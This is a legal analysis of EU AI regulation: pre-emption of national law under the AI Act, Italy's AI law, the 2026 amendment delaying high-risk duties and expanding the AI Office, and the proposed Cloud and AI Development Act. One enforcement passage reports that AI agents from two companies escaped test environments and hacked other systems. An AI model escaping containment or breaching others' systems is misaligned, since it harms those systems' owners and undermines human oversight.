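The best defence of the Act is that lawmakers can deliberately leave a system without duties. The Parliament and the Council considered which uses of AI were dangerous enough to need special rules and concluded that most were not. If each state could then add its own rules for translation apps or spam filters, a company could no longer tell from the Act's risk tiers what it has to do. A developer with five employees would have to check 27 legal systems, even if its product was low-risk in all but one.

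*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, found broadly positive views of the Act. Companies stressed the benefits of common standards and a level playing field across member states.

The Irish lawyer Scannell (2026), in *The executive order that proved Brussels right*, points to the United States, which has no comparable federal AI law. A presidential order instead directs federal agencies to consider making grants conditional on states not enacting or enforcing conflicting AI laws. It also tells the Federal Trade Commission to explain how an existing ban on deceptive practices overrides some state laws. The EU's method has advantages over this approach. An elected parliament and the governments in the Council had to agree on the AI Act, though they settled much of it in closed meetings, and the Act put at least some rules in place of the national power it removed.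 However, the American example does not show that the EU needed to cover low-risk systems as well.

The Act's defenders can also reply that member states keep their general laws. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies whether a manager or an algorithm rejects the applicant, and laws against fraud, defamation and dangerous driving work the same way. The legislature clearly assumes that such laws continue to apply to AI. Under one recital in the Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendment, authorities should prevent overlaps when they supervise national laws.

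This reduces the loss of power considerably, though it is hard to say by how much. Some practices are possible only with AI, so a law against them can restrict AI systems without using the term. Camilla Burelli, a scholar of EU law in Milan, also notes in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025) that the Act leaves states a good deal of room in places, so its harmonisation may not be full in the strict sense. But she thinks the Act applies to AI in every sector it does not expressly exclude, even those for which it has no detailed rules.

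Harmonisation seems most justified for the sale of AI products and least justified for their use by public bodies within one country, but the Act does not distinguish between the two.

### Could a state ban emotion recognition in shops?

Suppose Belgium wants to stop shops from using cameras to read customers' moods, for instance to choose which advertisement to show them. There are good reasons for such a ban. A research review quoted by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that nobody can "confidently infer happiness from a smile".

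Belgium first has to check what the Act covers. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. A camera that only counts customers is outside this definition. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, so the shop may not use it on its cashiers. The Act does not ban its use on customers, but it treats the system as high-risk and requires the shop to inform them.

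The obvious exceptions do not help. States may adopt stricter rules to protect workers, but that exception does not cover customers. They may also restrict remote biometric identification, but this camera infers moods without identifying anyone. The GDPR lets states add limits on the use of biometric data, but its definition covers only data that can identify a person uniquely, so that clause may not apply either.

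Belgium's best argument is in the Act's list of high-risk systems. The list covers biometric systems, including emotion recognition, only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". That wording would make little sense if national law could never forbid them. Under recital 63, which names tools that detect emotions, a high-risk label does not make a system lawful under national law. A supplier would reply that the recital refers to national law "compatible with Union law", and that recital 1 requires explicit permission for any restriction.

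The argument also leads to an odd result for systems that process no personal data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention a German system for shops and advertising screens whose developers claim it works this way. If the developers are right, the system is outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only systems that use biometric data, a type of personal data. The system would then escape the high-risk duties, and Belgium would lose its best argument for a ban. But recital 1 would still apply, because the system would remain an AI system.

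Belgium would also have to notify its draft under the 2015 directive on technical rules, because a ban on using a product counts as a technical rule. The usual three-month wait would be extended to six months if the Commission or another state issued a detailed opinion against the draft.

If the Act does pre-empt the ban, only the treaty's own exceptions remain:

- Article 114(4) lets a state keep an existing law for major reasons such as public policy, health or the protection of the working environment. Belgium's law would be new.
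- Article 114(5) allows new laws, but only to protect the environment or the working environment. The state must have new scientific evidence of a problem that is specific to it and that arose after the EU measure. Cameras misread smiles in every country, and a customer's privacy is not an environmental matter.

In both cases, the state must notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the law. If it does not decide in time, the law counts as approved.

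So Belgium almost certainly could not ban the sale of such systems. It has a respectable case for banning their use in shops, but a supplier could contest the ban for years. Belgium could reduce this risk with a law that does not single out AI, such as a ban on setting prices according to a customer's mood. A general ban on reading customers' moods would be unreasonable, since good shop assistants do this too.

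### What the states kept

Member states kept several important powers under the Act:

- **National security and defence.** The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- **Police facial recognition.** The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, and only if national law allows it. A state can refuse altogether or set stricter conditions.
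- **Workers.** States may keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements that do so.
- **Penalties.** States decide on fines within the Act's maximum amounts, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses. They also decide whether to fine public bodies.

The AI Act's national security exemption is broader than the one the Court accepted in the data retention cases. In those cases, EU law applied whenever a government gave orders to a phone company, even for reasons of national security. The Act's exemption depends on what the system is used for, whatever kind of body uses it, so a private contractor analysing data for an intelligence service can be outside the Act. If the police later use the same system to investigate theft, the Act applies.

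The exception for workers is also broad. A state could probably ban software that scores warehouse staff minute by minute, even if the Act would allow it. Tenants or customers scored by similar software have to rely on the Act and on general national laws.

### Italy's AI law

Italy tested how much room the Act leaves for national legislation. Its government approved an AI bill in April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the Act, and notified the bill to the Commission that August. In November the Commission sent a detailed opinion, and Italy risked infringement proceedings if it ignored the opinion.

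The opinion is confidential, and accounts of it differ. Burelli, relying on an Italian parliamentary record, reports that the opinion formally concerned only two articles, on labels for AI content and on the location of data centres. *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes objections to almost every main part of the bill, including its limits on AI that is not high-risk. Perhaps the Commission formally objected to two articles and commented more loosely on the others.

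The changes, as Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, describes them, go well beyond those two articles:

| Subject | The government's bill | After parliament's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A visible "IA" mark at the start and end of AI-made broadcasts | Deleted |
| Data centres | Public buyers should favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | They may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
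| Definition of AI models | Broader than the Act's | Refers to the Act |
| Health care | Patients must learn of the AI's benefits and its decision logic | Patients have a right to know that AI is in use |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and legal research | Judges must make every decision on law, facts and evidence |

The Italian rule on labels was stricter than the Act, which requires that people can recognise AI content but does not require a mark at the start and end of a programme. Even a rule identical to the Act's would have been a problem, because the Court has held since 1973 that states may not copy a regulation into national law in a way that hides its European origin. People would then no longer know that the EU's courts have the final say on what the regulation means.

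Italy's AI law took effect on 10 October 2025 and is, according to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*, the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU. *Principi e finalità della legge italiana* explains that Article 1 requires consistency with the AI Act, whereas the bill had referred more generally to EU law. Under Article 3(5) of the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Hogan Lovells traces this provision to Italy's exchanges with the Commission. Article 3(4) protects the sovereignty of the state ("la sovranità dello Stato") from unlawful interference through AI.

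A national parliament thus passed an AI law and declared in it that the law added nothing to the EU's rules. This strongly supports the critics of pre-emption, though the law does more than the declaration suggests. It makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime and requires lawyers and other professionals to tell their clients which AI systems they use. Creating the crime is easy to justify, because states keep most of their power over criminal law. The duty to inform clients is harder to reconcile with Article 3(5), unless a court treats it as a rule of professional conduct rather than a rule about AI.

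The Italian law may also have made the rules less clear. Agrati points out that it refers to the AI Act for whatever it does not itself cover, so a civil servant might wrongly conclude that Italian law comes first. Civil servants cannot ask the Court of Justice for guidance, and a wrong decision may stand until someone sues. She also doubts that the changes removed the risk of infringement proceedings. Burelli thought that most of the bill she examined would be superfluous even if it did not conflict with EU law, and that its purpose was mainly political. This seems too harsh for the final law as a whole, because every state has to name its supervisory authorities and set penalties.

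Italy did resist on one point. It chose government agencies as supervisors, although the Commission had stressed that supervisors need full independence, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*. Jones Day's *Italy’s AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026) reports that the government gave preliminary approval to the implementing decrees only on 10 June 2026.

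### Who enforced the Act under the 2024 text

The states kept much more power to enforce AI rules than to write them. As Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the division, the member states appoint the authorities that supervise the market, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models:

| Subject | Supervisor under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses and high-risk systems | National authorities |
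| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | National authorities, in most cases |
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office |
| A system built on a general-purpose model by the same company | The AI Office, with the powers of a market authority |

If a Spanish authority finds that recruitment software breaks the AI Act, it can order the company to correct it or withdraw it from the Spanish market. If another member state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not make the authority in a company's home state the lead regulator, so Ireland has no special role in supervising AI systems from companies based in Dublin.

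The AI Office took little existing power from the member states, because hardly any of them had supervised general-purpose models before. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models and no AI Office. A 2026 amendment gave the office more systems to supervise and delayed the duties for high-risk systems.

The Commission expected national enforcement of the Act to require only one to 25 full-time employees per member state, although it noted that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small states and 150 to 250 in large ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the estimate "dangerously optimistic", because the same authorities would have to both look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks and examine the algorithms that decide on welfare benefits.

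## The 2026 AI Act amendment: delay for legal certainty, and more power for the AI Office

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them because much of what companies needed to comply did not exist yet. It would also have put the AI Office in sole charge of more AI systems. Parliament and the Council agreed to both changes in June 2026, but they fixed the new dates themselves and kept more systems under national supervision than the Commission had proposed.

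### Late standards, late guidance and late authorities

In its proposal *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), COM(2025) 836, the European Commission pointed to several delays. The technical standards for high-risk systems, the guidance and other compliance tools were not ready. Member states had also been slow to name the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that check certain systems before sale.

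These delays were a practical problem for a company that makes exam-marking software. The Act requires good data and human oversight, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet such requirements. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself how good its data must be, and in some states it has no national authority to ask.

Both the EU and its member states were at fault. Some member states missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities. But the standards come from European bodies working at the Commission's request, and the Commission itself was responsible for producing much of the missing guidance. The Commission did not say in its explanatory memorandum how many states were late, which would have helped readers judge whether the states could supervise AI themselves.

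### A flexible start or a fixed date

| | Start under the 2024 text | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

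Under the Commission's plan, the countdown to the rules taking effect would have started when the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. Standards could count as support, but so could the Commission's own guidelines. The aim was sensible, since it is hard to justify imposing a duty without explaining how to meet it.

But legal certainty also requires that companies can foresee when a duty will bind them. A recruitment-software company planning its 2027 budget would have known only the latest possible date. The duty could have applied earlier, with six months' notice, if the Commission decided that the available support, some of which it produced itself, was good enough.

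The fixed dates are clearly better in this respect, but they will apply even if the standards are not ready. In a recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union call on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", expressly for the sake of legal certainty, but the recital is not binding. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same problem in December 2027, unless the EU postpones the duties a second time. The Commission's plan had the same weakness, because its latest possible dates did not depend on the standards either.

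This certainty disadvantages the people whom the Act protects. The fixed dates are the latest in the Commission's plan, so Parliament and the Council gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed and ruled out an earlier start. Under the proposal, the Act might have protected someone whom a badly designed program rejects for a job in the autumn of 2027.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model if the company has lawfully sold at least one unit of it by then. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if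 their design does not change.

### Six days before the deadline

Companies could not be sure of the extra time until the last week of July 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed over the Act's list of product safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

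In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament presented the postponement as a way "to prevent legal uncertainty". The obvious criticism is that the EU had caused much of that uncertainty itself. For eight months, the law required companies to be ready by 2 August while the Commission was publicly asking to change it. Careful companies paid for tests and lawyers, while competitors could put off those expenses by betting on the delay. More companies may make that bet next time, which would make the new dates less credible.

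Keeping the old date would probably have been worse, because the duties would have applied without standards and, in some states, without anyone to enforce them. The criticism is fairer if it is about timing. The states had already missed their own deadline in August 2025, but the Commission didn't propose a change until November.

Some of the Act's other duties started on time. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers of generative AI already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark its output as artificial, two months less than the Commission had proposed. On the same day, a ban that Parliament and the Council had added during the negotiations took effect. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent.

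### Overlaps with product safety law

The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with EU product safety laws "in accordance with the principle of complementarity and proportionality". Complementarity here means that the laws should fit together. A manufacturer of medical devices, for instance, should be able to assess the risks of its AI within the risk management system it already runs.

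According to one recital, the AI Act complements these product laws without duplicating them, but other parts of the amendment suggest that Parliament and the Council were less sure. They exempted machinery from most of the Act because it might overlap with the machinery rules, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission must identify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching AI Act duty can be limited.

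This should spare manufacturers some double work. Until the Commission has adopted these acts, however, they cannot know exactly which duties will remain.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The AI Office already had powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendment makes these powers exclusive and extends them to systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

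| AI system | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed the model, or from another company in its group | The AI Office |
| An assistant built into a very large social network | The AI Office |
| Recruitment software that a Spanish start-up builds on another company's model | National authorities, while the AI Office supervises the model |
| AI in a medical device or a lift | National authorities |

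Companies and public bodies that use these systems but do not provide them fall under the AI Office's supervision only if they belong to the provider's group. A Belgian employer that uses an American chatbot to sort job applications therefore remains under Belgian supervision.

The Commission's proposal left only AI in regulated products to national authorities. The final text adds exceptions for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, AI in the administration of justice, and AI systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists most of these as areas "where national authorities remain competent".

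The exceptions for infrastructure and justice depend on what a system is for, so they cover a tool that a large AI company sells to a court. The exception for police forces, border authorities and financial institutions depends on who provides the system. It matters only if the institution or its group also developed the underlying model, and few police forces have done so. If a police force buys a system that a company built on its own model, the AI Office normally supervises the company, while the national authority supervises how the police use the system.

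The wording is also unclear, because the exception refers to a paragraph of the AI Act that deals with financial institutions, not the police. None of the exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms.

### What the AI Office may do, and what national authorities may ask

The Commission had wanted to define the AI Office's powers, including the power to impose fines, later in implementing acts. This would have let the Commission set the powers of part of its own administration. Parliament and the Council instead wrote the powers into the law and left the Commission to set only procedural details, such as access to the case file.

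AI Office officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not decide whether the investigation is needed. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review whether the decision to search is lawful. The AI Office can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. The money goes to the EU budget.

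These are considerable powers for EU officials to use on national territory, although the Commission has long had similar ones in competition cases. National authorities keep some influence:

- They can ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it will not.
- The AI Office must notify them before it restricts or withdraws a system on their market.
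- A national authority must assist the AI Office when an investigation on its territory involves a public body's data or AI system.

However, they cannot overrule the AI Office, because they have no vote like the one data protection authorities can use against a lenient regulator under the GDPR. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, which had stressed to Italy that AI supervisors need full independence from government.

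The final text gives the states more room than the proposal did on one point, the testing of AI in cars, aircraft and similar products under real conditions. The Commission had suggested voluntary agreements between itself and interested governments. Under the final text, each state decides whether to allow such tests and adopts its own framework, which must meet common requirements. The state has to notify the Commission but does not need its agreement.

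### Two sentences on subsidiarity

The European Commission addressed subsidiarity in two sentences, saying that the EU had adopted the AI Act and that "amendments to that Regulation need to be made at EU level". This reasoning is sufficient for the delay, because no national parliament can change a date in an EU regulation. It does not justify the transfer of supervision, because it does not address whether a national authority can supervise a chatbot well enough. The Commission could have used the same two sentences to justify moving every supervisory task in the Act to Brussels.

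The adopted text has no recital on subsidiarity, but it gives practical reasons for the transfer, namely coherence, clarity, effectiveness and the reach of the systems concerned. These would probably be enough under the Court's existing case law. On Ćapeta's approach, the Commission's two sentences would look like the kind of formula she criticises.

The Commission could have made a good case for the transfer. Only the Commission may supervise general-purpose models, and a chatbot's behaviour depends largely on its model. If an Irish authority supervised the chatbot and the AI Office supervised the model, both might investigate the same company over the same fault and reach different conclusions. Experts who can examine such models are also scarce, and 27 authorities would compete for them.

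This need comes partly from the EU's earlier decision to put models under the Commission, much as the country-of-origin principle helped create the need for the Digital Services Act. The transfer also covers systems sold in only one member state. If a French company trains its own model and sells a homework tutor based on it only in France, the AI Office supervises the tutor, although it is hard to see why France could not.

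A smaller question is whether Article 114 is a sufficient legal basis for the amendment. The Commission chose it "in line with the original legal basis", but the AI Act is also based on Article 16, which covers personal data. The amendment itself lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI. A challenge on this ground would probably fail, because the amendment's main aim is still to make the Act's market rules work.

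The proposal also came without an impact assessment. The Commission called its changes technical and argued that there were no policy options it could usefully compare. Parliament and the Council showed otherwise in the negotiations when they replaced a flexible start with fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to drop the obligation to register systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council kept it in shorter form.

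AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argued that the Commission was using an accelerated procedure, meant for purely technical amendments, to make far-reaching changes in both digital omnibus proposals, and that this contradicted proportionality and subsidiarity. This legal argument goes too far, because haste alone does not show that the member states could have achieved the same aims or that the rules are excessive. But haste does leave less evidence for the choices made, and a lack of evidence was the weakness of the vehicle-return rule that the Court annulled.

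The Commission did publish a working paper on costs, and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, so a court would have had some evidence to examine, at least on the burden for companies. The time limit for a government to seek annulment ended in October 2026, so a new challenge would have to come through another route, such as a case brought by a company that the AI Office has fined.

### The opinions of parliaments and the European Central Bank

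The Council registered five texts from national parliaments on the AI proposal as "opinions" on subsidiarity and proportionality, and none as a "reasoned opinion". They therefore appear to be political comments:

| Sender | Received in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Senate | 24 February | The AI proposal, the data omnibus and digital wallets for businesses |
| Dutch Senate | 5 March | The AI proposal and the data omnibus |
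| Portuguese Parliament | 13 March | The AI proposal |
| Czech Chamber of Deputies | 23 March | The AI proposal, the data omnibus, business wallets and the EU's data strategy |
| Romanian Senate | 30 March | The AI proposal |

The Council's covering notes record no particular objection for the opinions of the Portuguese Parliament, the Czech Chamber of Deputies and the Italian Senate, and for the texts from the Romanian and Dutch Senates. As with the data omnibus, this label does not show what position a parliament took.

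The EU affairs committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies formally checked the AI proposal and the data omnibus together for compliance with subsidiarity under the protocol. The title of the resulting document, the Camera dei deputati's *Documento approvato dalla XIV Commissione nell’ambito della verifica di sussidiarietà*, mentions the check but does not indicate a breach.

Even if all six texts had been reasoned opinions against the AI proposal, they would have counted for only seven votes, 11 short of a yellow card. National parliaments had little reason to resist a delay that gave their own governments more time. The transfer of supervision deserved closer attention, but as with the GDPR, the changes that protected national authorities came from negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council.

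The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also commented on the proposal. Its president, Christine Lagarde, sent the *ECB Opinion* (2026) to the Council on 13 March. The ECB issued the opinion on its own initiative, explaining that the proposal affected its supervision of banks.

This was about which EU body does what, and had little to do with national sovereignty. Under the proposal, the AI Office could have become an additional supervisor for a bank that built a credit-scoring system on its own general-purpose model. The exception for financial institutions largely removes that problem, whether or not the central bank's opinion led to it.

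According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed the requirement that the AI Office and national AI authorities cooperate, but wanted a clear role for national data protection authorities. The final text confirms that bodies protecting fundamental rights keep any existing power to demand information directly from companies, but they obtain documents kept under the AI Act through the authority that supervises the AI system.

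### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers come from the original 2024 Act and would have taken effect without the amendment.

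The AI Office needs staff to use its new powers. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for the tasks the amendment adds, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It weighed this cost against savings for the member states, which no longer have to supervise the systems transferred to the AI Office. Those savings are probably modest, because every state still needs an authority for all the other systems. The final text requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but gives no number.

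The first large test may concern two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

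Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The second exemption fits the companies' case better, because they develop models to sell them. It is meant to let developers experiment without treating every prototype as a finished product.

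The exemption has limits that could help the Commission. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is acting outside the test environment. The company could reply that it never intended a real-world test, and that an accident during an exempt test does not change what kind of test it was. The exemption also applies only before a model's release. If the model was already on sale, the company could not rely on it, and the Commission could ask whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce the model's risks.

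The Commission knew that companies found the research exemptions unclear. In its 2025 proposal it promised guidance on them "with priority", mentioning medicines and medical devices in particular. The amendment changed other parts of the same article but left both exemptions as they were. A company could therefore challenge a fine on grounds of legal certainty, arguing that it could not have foreseen that the Act covered its tests.

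The planned investigations support the case for EU supervision of general-purpose models. A few companies, many of them based outside the EU, supply these models to the whole EU, and 27 authorities inspecting the same model would mostly repeat each other's work. But enforcement then depends on the Commission alone. If it decides for political reasons not to pursue an American company, no national authority can use the Act against that company's model.

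The case for central supervision by the AI Office is much weaker for the ordinary use of AI by employers, schools and welfare offices, where local knowledge matters as much as it does for most GDPR complaints. The amendment leaves most of this supervision to the member states, but those that have not named an authority are not doing it. The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, yet in these states a worker whose employer uses a prohibited system to read emotions has no AI authority to complain to.

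A government in that position cannot convincingly argue that it would supervise AI better than the Commission. The states that named their authorities on time have a better argument, though the Court's ruling against Estonia limits how far they can rely on it in a subsidiarity case.

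## The Cloud and AI Development Act: European sovereignty against national choice

The AI Act mainly regulates what companies sell, but the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would also regulate what governments buy. Public bodies would normally have to use cloud services that meet EU criteria, and the Commission could overrule a government that accepts too much foreign control over its data. Both sides of the debate appeal to sovereignty, but some mean the EU's independence from American companies and others mean a state's freedom to decide for itself.

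### Data centres and government cloud contracts

Cloud computing lets customers use a provider's computers over the internet instead of running their own. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) describes two problems. The EU has too few data centres, and most of them are in a few places. Three non-EU companies also control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. A foreign government could order a non-EU provider to hand over European data or cut off a service.

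The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. Any state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", issue a general permit for it in advance, and complete the permit procedure for each project there within 12 months. The Commission could also select strategic projects for EU support.

For government contracts, the proposal sets four "Union assurance levels". Level 1 would be the basic requirement for all public bodies. Every two years, each state would have to identify the public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as energy, justice and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. The main criteria come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and, for level 4, from Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026):

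| Level | Main conditions | Could a US-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps equipment and customer data there, unless the public body asks otherwise | Probably, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | An independent audit confirms that no foreign state or owner can reach the data or disrupt the service | Possibly, if it separates its European operations |
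| 3 | No foreign control, and staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting set conditions |
| 4 | No foreign control over the provider or its software | No |

Most public services would stay at the bottom of this scale. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. In *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, the law firm William Fry expects around a fifth of workloads to be at level 2, and the same article on Mondaq puts about 1% at level 4.

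Other parts of the proposal are milder. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give some credit for European technology, but the Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120. Two voluntary schemes would let the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of member states, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported, and let public bodies share spare capacity.

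### Two legal bases and "public order"

The proposal has two legal bases. Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers the support for research and AI projects. Because that article concerns industry, this part of the proposal may not harmonise national laws. The rules on data centres and cloud contracts do harmonise national laws and rest on Article 114.

The cloud criteria can meet the conditions from the tobacco ruling, because differing national criteria could hamper trade. France, for instance, has its own security certificate, SecNumCloud, which limits foreign ownership. If other states write different criteria, a Finnish provider may have to prove its independence again in each country. The argument is weaker for building permits, because a slow permit office in Italy delays Italian and foreign investors alike.

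The ban on certain suppliers is harder to present as a market measure. It removes no barrier between member states, though it could prevent one if governments would otherwise adopt different bans. The Commission justifies it mainly as protecting "public order". This helps the EU exclude American companies under trade law, because the World Trade Organization agreement that opens EU public contracts to its other members allows exceptions for public order. But Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union lists "maintaining law and order" among the essential functions of the member states, so a government could use the same justification to object that the EU is doing the state's job.

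### Could the states do this alone?

The proposal's recital on subsidiarity only repeats the treaty's wording. The Commission gives fuller reasons in its explanatory memorandum, arguing that EU action would spread data centres more evenly, prevent a "race to the bottom" between states, and help buyers who lack information about cloud providers.

States can build data centres themselves, since they control the land, the permits and much of the planning for the electricity grid. No single state can solve the uneven spread of data centres across the EU, but the proposal does little about it directly, since each state chooses its own zones. The proposal would also do little to stop states from competing to lower environmental standards. States would have to use the same indicators when they set requirements for data centres in the zones, but the proposal sets no common limits.

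The duty to create a zone could also be unwelcome. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and an Irish government might reasonably want fewer of them. The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) reports that the university's researchers have similar worries about rapid expansion and the limited attention to its social impact.

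States can also choose their own cloud suppliers, and their choices partly caused the current dependence. But a state cannot easily create, on its own, a label that every other state accepts. A town council can't check whether an American company's "sovereign cloud" is beyond the reach of American courts. With a common label, one assessment would serve buyers in all 27 states, and a small European provider could use it to sell abroad. This is a specific reason of the kind Ćapeta asks for, and it strongly supports common criteria.

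It does not show that public bodies must use the label. The Commission did at least compare a voluntary framework with a mandatory one before preferring the latter. It argues that most services would not need the highest levels and that public purchasing can create demand for European providers. The Court would probably find this sufficient under the "manifestly inappropriate" standard from *Vodafone*.

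The requirement to use a recognised service is hardest to defend at level 1. A municipal swimming pool would have to use one for its online bookings, yet the large American companies could probably qualify, so the rule would do little to reduce dependence on them. Irion and Warso expect the proposal as a whole to preserve the status quo. The requirement would achieve more at levels 3 and 4, but those levels cover the courts, police and armed forces, where a state has the strongest claim to decide for itself.

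### Who decides where a ministry keeps its secrets

The proposal expressly includes national security and defence among the fields that states must assess, and none of its articles exempts them. The AI Act has an exemption for both. The national security clause may therefore matter more here than in the data retention cases, which concerned orders to private phone companies rather than a defence ministry's choice of provider for its own files.

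The Commission can reasonably answer that EU law already governs how ministries award contracts, including many defence contracts, and that a state claiming a security exception has to justify it. But those rules mostly require fair competition and leave ministries to decide what they need, whereas the new rules would remove part of that choice.

The Commission also argues that the proposal respects subsidiarity and proportionality because the states carry out the risk assessments. A recital leaves it to them to decide how sensitive the information in a cloud service may be. Article 29(5) weakens this safeguard considerably, because the Commission can set another level through an implementing act if it finds that a state has chosen an inappropriate one. A qualified majority in a committee of national representatives can block the draft act, but the state concerned has no veto. An exemption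 for national security, or a right for the state to keep its own assessment in that field, would remove most of the problem.

The proposal also affects how a state organises itself, because a city could join the Commission's purchasing scheme even if its national government stayed out. Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Andrii Paziuk's argument that the proposal treats public institutions mainly as customers and neglects their need to remain able to perform their legal duties. That criticism is fair, but EU rules to address it would probably reach further into national administration.

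### A ministry that wants to keep its American provider

The Commission's research centre defines EU digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). This means independence from foreign companies and governments. When a national parliament speaks of sovereignty, it may instead mean that its own state, not the EU, should decide. An EU law can increase the first kind of sovereignty while reducing the second.

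Suppose Lithuania's justice ministry keeps its court files with an American company that has data centres in several EU countries. The ministry fears a Russian attack more than an American court order, and it values having copies of its files in many places. Under the proposal, the following could happen:

1. Lithuania finds that the courts matter for public order and chooses level 2. The American company passes the audit, so the ministry can keep it.
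2. The Commission considers the risk of foreign access too high and requires level 3.
3. The company no longer qualifies, because an American parent controls it. The Commission could recognise the United States as an exception, but William Fry considers level 3 closed in practice to an American company acting alone, because the US CLOUD Act reaches its data wherever it stores them.
4. The ministry has at most 12 months to move its files to another provider.

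A public body may depart from the required level if no suitable service exists, if a similar tender failed in the past year, or if the cost would be disproportionate. But these exceptions apply to buying a service, and the text does not make clear whether they also excuse a ministry from moving to a service that meets the required level.

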